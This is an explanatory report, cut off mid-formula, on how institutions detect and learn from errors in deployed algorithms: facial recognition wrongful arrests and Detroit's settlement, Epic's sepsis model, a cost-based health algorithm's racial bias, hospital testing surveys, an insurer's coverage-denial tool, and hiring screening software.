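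Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If an anonymous tip led police to an innocent man who looks no more like the culprit than the others in the lineup, the witness might pick him 10% of the time. The witness is then six times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. But if software found the innocent man by searching hundreds of thousands of faces for the closest match, the witness might pick him 50% of the time. The witness is then only 1.2 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one.

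Suppose the suspect had a 25% chance of being guilty before the lineup. A pick raises that to 67% if police found him through the tip, but only to 29% if they found him through the software. These figures are invented, but they show how a detective can believe that a witness has confirmed the match when the lineup has added almost nothing. A larger database doesn't solve the problem. It is more likely to include the culprit, but when it doesn't, it is more likely to include an innocent person who looks very much like him.

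Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken identification, told the Post that a witness may be unable to tell such a lookalike from the culprit. "Of course they're going to pick him," he said. The lineup in Williams's case was even weaker because the contractor had no memory of the thief and repeated the software's comparison using the same footage.

Better evidence would connect the suspect to the crime as well as to the picture. Miami police jailed Jason Vernau for three days in July 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, after facial recognition correctly identified him in a bank's video. He had cashed a legitimate $1,500 cheque at the same branch that day, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. More accurate software could not have prevented the arrest, but his lawyer said the time of the transaction would have revealed the mistake.

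### What the Washington Post's review found

The Post identified 75 American police departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 did not show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

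This was 15 of the 23 departments whose practice the Post could judge, or 65%. The true share among the 40 that supplied records could be anywhere from 38%, if all 17 unclear departments had corroborated every match, to 80%, if none had. Departments that keep no records or refuse to share them may well be less careful. The review also counted departments rather than arrests, so a department with one lapse counted the same as one with many. An arrest made without independent evidence is also not necessarily an arrest of the wrong person. The finding is about how police reached their decisions, and it helps explain why harms repeat because it shows that many departments had written down the lesson but their officers had not followed it.

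After two men beat a security guard on a railway platform near St Louis, a detective searched a database of mug shots using a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. The local policy warned officers not to rely on the results alone. The guard had a brain injury and remembered very little. In August 2021 he first pointed to another man's photo, but an officer kept prompting him until he chose Christopher Gatlin's. The police complaint said only that Gatlin "has been identified". Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge threw out the identification in 2024 and prosecutors dropped the case. In court, the lead detective agreed that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

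### Florence, Kentucky, and the Osorio ruling

The Post also reported that police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested people in four cases after facial recognition searches, without independent corroboration. One defendant had pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were pending. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use common sense.

In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence. A detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a still from the bank's camera through facial recognition software, which returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a different man's Facebook profile. Kilmer settled on Osorio as the suspect and wrote in his warrant request that he had used "investigatory tools", according to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026). Osorio spent about two weeks in jail, and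 prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) dates Osorio's arrest to 2024, but Uniting Now, a newsletter with a more detailed chronology, gives 9 January 2025. On either date, police arrested him before the Post's article could have warned them, and his case may be one of the three then pending. Florence did not need the article to know about the risk, however, since its own policy, according to Osorio's complaint, allowed officers to use a match only as a lead.

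Osorio sued Kilmer, who claimed qualified immunity, an American legal rule that protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. Courts usually look for an earlier case with similar facts that would have warned the official. The first victims of a new technology may have no such case to cite. A court can also grant immunity without deciding whether the official broke the law, so the next victim may still have no case to cite.

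In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to grant Kilmer immunity at that stage. He ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and saw good reason to think that Osorio would not have faced a warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified him. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not establish that he is liable, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

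### New cases in Fargo and Florida

Two other lawsuits filed in 2026 describe similar arrests. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that Angela Lipps of Tennessee is seeking $10 million from the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective after she was arrested for a bank fraud committed more than 1,200 miles from where she was. Her complaint alleges that Fargo's police had no policy or training on facial recognition, and that police in neighbouring West Fargo had considered the result too weak for charges.

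In Florida, Robert Dillon is suing over his arrest on suspicion of trying to lure a child in a town more than 300 miles from his home. He was arrested after facial recognition software reported a "93% match". The sheriff's office that runs the system says that it trains officers never to treat results as matches and that only the arresting officer is to blame, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful* (2026).

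The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests in January 2025. By April 2026 the ACLU had counted at least 14, and in June CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the total at over a dozen. The increase can't show that such arrests are becoming more common, because cases can take years to emerge. Gatlin's 2021 arrest, for instance, was not reported until the Post's review. But Lipps was arrested in July 2025, more than four years after Williams sued Detroit, so publicity about the earlier case had not been enough to prevent her arrest.

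A lack of memory could explain what happened in Fargo if, as alleged, the police there had no policy. It does not explain St Louis or Florence well, because the warning was in each department's own rules. In Levitt and March's terms, the lesson had been written down but had not become a routine. A detective who reads that a match is "only a lead" learns that the match is insufficient, but not what further evidence would be enough. Automation bias may also have made the match seem stronger than it was.

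### Detroit's first policy and the arrest of Porcha Woodruff

Detroit bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. According to BridgeDetroit, a local news site, the city's Board of Police Commissioners approved the first one in 2019. The policy limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, required a supervisor to approve any match that an analyst had verified, and prohibited arrests based solely on a match.

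BridgeDetroit and Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* also place Williams's case in 2019, but the complaint dates his arrest to 9 January 2020, and Michigan Public also gives January 2020. The difference matters for judging the policy because police arrested Williams after the board had adopted one, although the ACLU says Detroit had none when they ran the search. Evidently nobody used the new policy to recheck earlier identifications.

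James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, said facial recognition used alone would misidentify people about 96% of the time. He also said the city had changed its policy so that an arrest like Williams's would never happen again.

In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes the investigation. A man had reported that a woman he had met that day helped someone rob him and take his car. A detective obtained petrol station footage of the woman, whose hat hid her forehead and eyebrows. A facial recognition search returned 73 candidates, and an analyst selected Woodruff from them. The court found no evidence of how he chose her.

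None of the people who checked the result had evidence against Woodruff that was independent of her resemblance to the woman in the footage. A second analyst reviewed the result and a manager confirmed it. The victim picked Woodruff's photo from a lineup, a police captain approved the warrant request, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed the warrant.

The day before the lineup, the man detectives had found driving the stolen car told them that the woman in the picture was a Facebook friend named Trinidad. Woodruff's criminal record mentioned a tattoo on her upper right arm, but the detective had seen none on the woman in the video.

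When the detective saw Woodruff in custody, she realised at once that police had the wrong person. She told her superior, who instructed her to keep the questioning short and check Woodruff's alibi. The detective later said that she could not disregard a valid warrant. She couldn't reach the prosecutor that day, and when she told the magistrate about the mistake, he or she replied that only a prosecutor or judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff went home on bond that evening and then to hospital with contractions. Prosecutors dropped the charges almost three weeks later.

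The arrest seems to have complied with the 2019 policy, at least formally. An analyst had verified the match, a supervisor had approved it, and the detective could cite the victim's identification as further evidence. The policy did not stop her from counting that identification, even though it came from a lineup that depended on the match. A department could therefore follow its rule and still repeat the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

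### Why Woodruff lost in court

Woodruff sued the detective, and in August 2025 Judge Judith Levy ruled for the detective. Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" and found the ACLU's arguments about facial recognition compelling, including that the search could have tainted the lineup. But Woodruff's lawyer had chosen not to make those arguments, so Levy could not decide the case on them. She added in a footnote that the detective would probably have had qualified immunity anyway, because nobody had cited an earlier case that would have warned the detective. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Woodruff planned to appeal and that Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling.

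The Osorio decision could begin to provide that warning. Michigan and Kentucky are in the same federal appeals circuit, and Levy noted that judges may consider decisions by other courts within it. But Osorio claims that the detective had only the match. A detective who adds a lineup, as the Detroit detective did, could still argue that no court has clearly ruled against the practice.

Qualified immunity also protects only individual officials, and different rules decide when a city itself is liable.

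### The settlement and the fall in searches

Detroit tightened its rules before any court required it to. Fortune (2024) reports that the new chief, James White, announced in August 2023 that officers must have other evidence that a suspect had the means and opportunity to commit the crime. Woodruff's arrest had become public by then, and Williams's lawsuit was continuing.

The settlement with Williams in June 2024 made such rules enforceable. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) lists the main requirements:

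- Police may not hold a lineup on the basis of a match alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
- A match and a lineup together are not enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document other evidence, and two supervisors must approve the request.
- Analysts must record the quality of the picture, and how many other photos of the suspect were in the database but did not come up. Prosecutors receive these forms if police charge anyone in the case.
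- Witnesses see one photo at a time, must say how confident they are, and may not be told that facial recognition identified anyone.

The first rule closes the gap in the 2019 policy. Others respond to particular faults in Williams's case, such as the search missing his current licence photo. Some would have made little difference to Woodruff. For example, the settlement bars police from using the photo that the search returned in a lineup, but in her case they had already used a different one, a mug shot from 2015.

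Searches then fell sharply, according to figures from BridgeDetroit and Biometric Update.

| Year | Searches by Detroit police | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | Police arrest Williams in January |
| 2021 | 136 | Williams sues in April |
| 2023 | 100 | Police arrest Woodruff in February; the chief announces tighter rules in August |
| 2024 | 28 | The city settles with Williams in June; new rules take effect in August |
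| 2025 | 9 | First full year under the new rules |

The department attributes the decline to the stricter rules, and the timing supports this. The settlement came in mid-2024, so the rules White announced in 2023, or the publicity about Woodruff, may also have contributed.

### What the falling numbers can show

Fewer searches mean fewer chances for a wrongful arrest, but they don't show that each search has become safer. In 2026, BridgeDetroit still counted only three known wrongful arrests in Detroit, the last of them Woodruff's. The absence of later cases is weak evidence that searches have become safer, because such arrests were rare relative to searches even under the old rules. If Detroit ran about 100 searches a year from 2017 to 2023, roughly one in 230 led to a known wrongful arrest. At that rate, the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 would have led to an average of 0.16 wrongful arrests,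 and the chance of seeing none would have been about 85%, even if the new rules had done nothing to make each search safer.

The share of searches that produce a lead is slightly more informative. In 2020, about 60% of Detroit's searches produced a possible match. In 2025, only one of the nine did. If the old rate still applied, a result that low would occur by chance about four times in 1,000. Analysts may have become stricter about what they call a lead, which would make searches safer. But police may instead be saving the tool for harder cases with worse pictures, or counting leads differently.

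The department could resolve much of this by tracking what happens after each search, but it told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how often facial recognition has led to an arrest or conviction. The settlement also required an audit of every case since 2017 in which police had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. In April 2026 the department said the audit was finished but could not immediately supply a summary of its findings. The three known victims, Williams, Woodruff and Michael Oliver, all found lawyers, and the audit could show whether there were others who did not.

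Searches could also move to other agencies. Detroit's police have spent nothing on facial recognition since 2022, but they can ask the Michigan State Police to run searches for them. The department says it includes these in its monthly reports to the Board of Police Commissioners. BridgeDetroit tried to check by requesting the state's records, and the state police first quoted $1,000. The settlement's restrictions on lineups appear to bind Detroit's detectives even when the state runs the search. But other Michigan police departments can also use the state's software, and the settlement does not bind them. The ACLU's lawyer Ramis Wadood told BridgeDetroit that similar problems were appearing across the state.

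The court can enforce the agreement only until mid-2028. Until then, Detroit may not weaken the protections and must tell the ACLU of Michigan before changing its policies on facial recognition or lineups. After that, the city could relax the protections. The evidence from airlines and NASA suggests that the city may also be forgetting the lesson by then, as staff who remember the arrests leave.

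### Should police use facial recognition at all?

Police argue that the technology gives them leads in serious cases that would otherwise stall. Federal investigators used it after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, along with phone location data, social media posts and other evidence, before securing more than 1,200 convictions. The Michigan State Police say that a ban would force examiners to compare images by hand, which would make investigations slower and more expensive and put the public at greater risk. Detroit's police accept that the tool has problems but consider it useful for identifying suspects.

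If police gave up the software, they would still rely on human witnesses, who also make mistakes. Witnesses' mistaken identifications were a factor in 986 exonerations in the United States since 1989, more than a quarter of the total, according to National Registry of Exonerations figures cited by the Post. This shows that investigations without AI can go wrong, but the number isn't directly comparable with the 14 known wrongful arrests, because it covers convictions over a much longer period and far more cases.

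The ACLU wants lawmakers to ban police use of facial recognition, as Boston, Minneapolis and San Francisco have done. In the ACLU of Michigan's announcement of the settlement, the ACLU's Nathan Freed Wessler called a ban the most effective way to avoid abuses and described Detroit's rules as a model for places without one. Another of Williams's lawyers, Phil Mayor, told Fortune that people arrested on the basis of a match and a lineup often face heavy pressure to plead guilty. Any innocent people who do will be missing from counts of wrongful arrests.

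Race is central to the ACLU's case. Seven of the eight people in the Post's count were Black. In federal tests in 2019, some software misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as it did White men. Biometric Update reports that the most accurate programs now show very small differences between groups in federal tests, although most programs still make more errors with darker skin. Even unbiased software could affect Black residents disproportionately if police used it mainly to look for Black suspects. All nine of Detroit's searches in 2025 were for Black men or boys.

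Better accuracy addresses only part of the objection. Laboratory tests use clear photos, and the Post found no independent test of the software as police use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list. More accurate software should find the culprit more often when he is in the database, but when he isn't, it may find a more convincing lookalike, which would make a lineup even less reliable.

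The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether departments will enforce a rule requiring independent evidence, and on how many crimes they solve with the tool that they could not have solved without it. The Post's review gives reason to doubt that departments will enforce such a rule, at least where they write it themselves and nobody outside checks compliance. There is hardly any public evidence on how many additional crimes the tool helps solve. Detroit could provide some, because it has nearly given up the technology, with one lead in a year. If it compared how many violent crimes with usable video it solved before and after 2024, it could roughly estimate how many went unsolved because it ran fewer searches.

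## Healthcare: what validation studies and hospital surveys show

Hospitals can compare a prediction with what later happened to the patient, whereas Detroit's police had no figures on what happened after their searches. Researchers have used these comparisons to show that some widely used medical models were much less accurate or fair than their buyers had reason to expect. Federal surveys have measured how many hospitals make the comparison themselves.

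### Testing a model on new patients

A developer usually builds a model from some patients' records and tests it on other patients from the same hospitals. External validation means testing it on patients from somewhere else. These patients may be older or sicker, and their doctors may order blood tests at different points in treatment, so a model that has learned the practices of the original hospitals can fail at a new one.

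Two measures matter especially to the staff who receive a model's alerts. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Per 1,000 stays, the results were roughly these:

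| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| Model stayed silent | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model detected 22 of 66 cases (33% sensitivity), so it missed two-thirds of them. Of its 181 alerts, 22 were correct (12% positive predictive value), so about seven in eight were false.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose another hospital has only 20 sepsis cases per 1,000 stays, and the model flags the same shares of sick and healthy patients as before. It would catch about seven cases and raise about 167 false alerts, so its positive predictive value would fall to 4%. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's positive predictive value, even if the model works equally well in both.

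### Epic's sepsis model and its replacement

Researchers often sum up a model's accuracy as the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range for outside tests from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that other Epic models also did worse, and varied more, in independent tests than in the company's own.

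Epic responded to the Michigan study by saying that customers could tailor the model. That had some merit because hospitals differ, but it left each customer to find the fault for itself. Part of the problem was in the design, because the model used antibiotic orders as a warning sign, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection.

In November 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four large health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers set both to catch 60% of cases, positive predictive value was 13–26% for the new version and 7–14% for the old. The redesign helped, but most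 alerts were still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours.

The study probably overstates the new version's performance somewhat. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases. The researchers also identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, which an alert may prompt a doctor to place. That would create a small data feedback loop, in which an alert helps produce the evidence that it was correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that this feedback was limited.

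Hospitals have been slow to adopt the replacement. Epic told the researchers that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. According to Wong and colleagues, all four health systems used the old version for live alerts until they switched, and the University of Michigan's data on the new one begin in November 2024. That was more than three years after Michigan's own researchers had published the old version's failings and two years after Epic had released a better one.

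Lack of knowledge can't explain the delay at Michigan. Switching takes work because a hospital has to train the new version and choose the score that triggers an alert. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so hospitals can't simply copy one another's settings. Guidelines also strongly recommend screening for sepsis, and a poor alert may have seemed better than none. Hospitals have little incentive to hurry, because a patient whose sepsis the model misses is unlikely to learn that a model was involved, and doctors might have missed the case without the model.

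Still, the four systems are a rare documented example of hospitals replacing a faulty model and measuring the improvement on their own patients. The study covers only two months at Emory and about 17 months at the site with the longest record, so it can't yet show that the improvement lasts. It also wasn't designed to show whether fewer patients died.

### Predicting cost instead of need

External validation compares a model's predictions with an outcome, so it can miss a fault in the choice of outcome. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues described such a fault in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses. It ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care, on the assumption that care for sicker people costs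 more.

But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the White patient's care will cost $8,000 next year and the Black patient's $6,200. If the programme accepts anyone whose predicted cost is above $7,000, it will accept only the White patient, even if the model predicts both costs perfectly.

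At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if equally sick patients had the same chance of enrolment, the share of enrolled patients who were Black would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Press reports identified the developer as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. The developer confirmed the problem in its own national data, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The experiment showed that a fix was available, but it did not show how many customers received it.

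In 2025, 59% of American hospitals used AI to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). This is close to what the 2019 algorithm did, though some of these models predict readmission or illness instead of cost. Nobody can tell from the main national survey how many hospitals still choose patients by predicted cost, because the questions published for 2023 and 2024 don't cover what a model predicts.

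A hospital could also test a cost-based model for bias and miss it. The 2019 algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so staff who compared its predictions with later spending would have found little wrong. They would have had to compare its scores with how ill the patients were, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Dutch agencies that searched their systems for nationality fields could likewise have missed the discrimination.

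### How many hospitals test their models

A university summary, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025), describes Paige Nong and colleagues' analysis of 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias.

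The figures improved the next year, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal report on the same survey. In 2024, 71% of hospitals using such models had tested most or all of them for accuracy, and 57% had done so for bias. After introducing their models, 58% monitored most or all of them. But 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know about bias, although the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology.

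Nearly all the improvement came from hospitals that belong to larger groups.

| Tested most or all models for | Type of hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% |
| Accuracy | Independent | 44% | 41% |
| Bias | Part of a multi-hospital system | 46% | 62% |
| Bias | Independent | 30% | 31% |

The small fall among independent hospitals may be due to chance, since only 37% of them used predictive models in 2024. Even so, the gap in accuracy testing grew from 22 to 35 percentage points, and the gap in bias testing grew from 16 to 31.

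These surveys probably overstate how much hospitals learn from testing. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, and they reported on themselves. A hospital also counts as having tested a model regardless of what it found or did next. For example, Michigan could truthfully have reported testing Epic's first sepsis model, which it went on using for years.

Since then hospitals have quickly adopted a different kind of AI, generative AI, which writes text such as notes of a patient's appointment. The share using it rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. Hospitals with the most thorough checks on predictive models seem to have been more cautious. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) compared hospitals by whether they tested most of their predictive models for accuracy, tested them for bias, and monitored them. Among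 hospitals that did all three, as many planned to introduce generative AI within a year as already used it. Among those that did only one, more than three times as many already used it as planned to.

A more recent survey found that 92% of the health systems surveyed evaluate AI tools from outside suppliers before using them, but only 44% have a dedicated place to test them (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *AI adoption by health systems is outpacing governance, infrastructure and strategy*, 2026). The evaluations ranged from formal protocols to small pilots and informal checks. The survey covered little more than two dozen health system leaders, too few to show whether the national rate has risen.

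### Why poorer hospitals test less

Testing a model requires staff who can analyse data, computer systems that can supply it, and money for both. Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* that these resources are often concentrated in academic medical centres. These centres can also build models for their own patients. Nong told the University of Minnesota that rural and other poorly resourced hospitals buy "off the shelf" models that developers may have designed for very different populations. Models may therefore most need testing at the hospitals least able to do it.

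Small hospitals treat too few patients to measure precisely how well a model works, and money alone wouldn't change that. Suppose a rural hospital treats 20 sepsis cases in a year and its model catches 12 of them. The measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. If 50 similar hospitals combined their results, they would have 1,000 cases and could measure sensitivity to within about three percentage points.

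When only large hospitals test AI tools, the sector learns mainly about large hospitals' patients. All four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study were large, and all had trained the new version on their own records, so the study can't show how well that version works without local training.

Gulamali and colleagues propose a national network in which more experienced health systems, technology suppliers, law firms and universities would help smaller hospitals to test and monitor models themselves. The United States used regional support centres to spread electronic records, and by 2014, 89% of participating providers had adopted at least some of the technology, compared with 58% of the others. The providers that joined may have been keener to begin with, and installing software is easier than testing it. Gulamali and colleagues also argue against making local testing compulsory before help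 is available, because poorer hospitals would then have to do without AI. Patients would lose a real benefit if the tool works, but might lose very little if it performs like Epic's first sepsis model.

### Recalls and adverse-event reports

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, can provide some shared record of product faults. When a manufacturer recalls a device, it has to notify affected customers, who then don't need to find the fault themselves. A recall may involve correcting the software without removing the product from the market.

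*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%), half of them within about 14 months of authorisation. Only 13 of the 43 had a reported study of how they performed in clinical use. Most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k). This route does not require a prospective trial on people, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information about clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. This association doesn't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that skip clinical studies may differ in other ways.

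A low recall rate is also weak evidence of safety, because a faulty device may never be recalled if nobody checks it. Many prediction tools inside health record systems reached hospitals without FDA review, so they don't appear in these figures. Epic's original sepsis model was one of them, and hospitals never received a recall notice for it.

Manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. These reports work better for a pump that stops than for a model that gives a wrong answer while working as designed. If software misses a tumour and the radiologist accepts the result, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later, and nobody may link the delay to the software. The reports also don't include how often hospitals used the device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

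ECRI, a patient safety organisation, began accepting reports of AI-related risks from health care providers in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). It could collect reports of faults in tools that the FDA doesn't review, but it will still depend on staff noticing the faults and having time to report them. Both have been problems in hospital incident reporting for years.

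### Coverage denials and nH Predict

Insurers can also harm patients by refusing to pay for care. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth Group used an algorithm named nH Predict to cut off care that their policies covered. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans.

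*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), written by a critic of the insurance industry, describes the main allegations. The algorithm predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million others in a database. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. According to internal documents, naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

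If staff did work to that target, the predictions would have partly caused the outcomes they predicted. A patient sent home on day 19 because the model predicted 19 days is recorded as a 19-day stay. Anyone who later checked the model against those records, or retrained it on them, would find its prediction correct.

When the suit began, UnitedHealth said the tool did not make coverage decisions. The company described it as a guide to what care a patient might need, and said decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. The surviving claims depend on who made the decisions, because the policies promised that clinical staff and physicians would make them, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's Payer. A doctor who signs whatever the model recommends might formally satisfy that promise, so how staff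 used the tool will matter.

No court has yet decided who is right. A judge allowed part of the case to continue in February 2025. In March 2026 the court granted at least some of the plaintiffs' requests for internal documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Payer's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In August the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). The court had still not decided whether the plaintiffs could represent everyone affected. Several of the original patients have died, and in *Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) the plaintiffs asked the court to let the executors of another, William Hull, take his place.

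The complaint alleges that about 90% of appeals against these denials succeeded but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure can't be the algorithm's error rate, although people often quote it that way. Out of 100,000 denials, these rates would produce 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800, so the true number of mistakes could be anything from 180 to nearly all 100,000.

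An insurer that counted only reversals would record an error rate of 0.18% and have little financial reason to look further. If 30,000 of the 100,000 denials were wrong, the insurer would pay for 180 of them, so d in the incentive formula, the share of harms it has to pay for, would be 0.006. Even for those 180, it might owe only the cost of the care it should have covered.

The 0.2% figure may not be typical. Across all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of 3.2 million refusals to approve care in advance, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to Potter. This appeal rate is 60 times the alleged 0.2%, although the two figures cover different kinds of decision. Nobody challenged the remaining refusals, about 2.8 million.

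NaviHealth also supplied nH Predict to Humana, another large insurer, which faces a similar lawsuit. If the allegations are true, the same product caused the same harm at both insurers, and neither would have learned much about it from so few appeals.

An insurer or regulator could get better information by having independent clinicians review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. The US health department's inspector general did this with Medicare Advantage denials from one week in 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused requests for advance approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample was not specific to nH Predict, but the same method could measure how often denials that follow its predictions are wrong.

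## Hiring: compliance checks and tests of screening software

Employers learn even less about their screening software's mistakes than insurers learn about theirs, because a patient whose insurer stops paying for care can appeal the decision, while a rejected job applicant usually gets a standard email or hears nothing. New York City has tried to address this by making employers test the software and publish the results.

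### How screening software rejects applicants

Some tools compare a CV with the job advertisement. Candidate Skills Match, from the personnel software company Workday, extracts the skills from both and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Others test applicants. The supplier Pymetrics had applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. Such a model favours people who resemble the existing staff, so it can repeat any bias in how the employer hired them.

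*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The average position drew 2,404 applications, and the models did not recommend 41.8% of them. At that rate, recruiters would probably never have looked at about 1,000 applications per position. Automated rejection has since become routine. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites a survey in which 73% of employers used AI in hiring decisions.

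Suppose 100 of those 1,000 people would have done the job well. The employer still has about 1,400 recommended applicants, so it will probably fill the post and notice nothing wrong. Like a lender, it never learns how the people it turned down would have done. The rejected applicants can't point out the mistake, because they don't know whether the software rejected them, a recruiter did, or another applicant was stronger.

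### The four-fifths rule

An employer can compare how often different groups pass screening even without knowing who would have done the job well. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. Under a rule of thumb from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American employment discrimination law, an impact ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, can prompt an investigation.

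If 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women pass, the women's impact ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, well below the threshold. Investigators also check whether chance could explain the gap, by calculating

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

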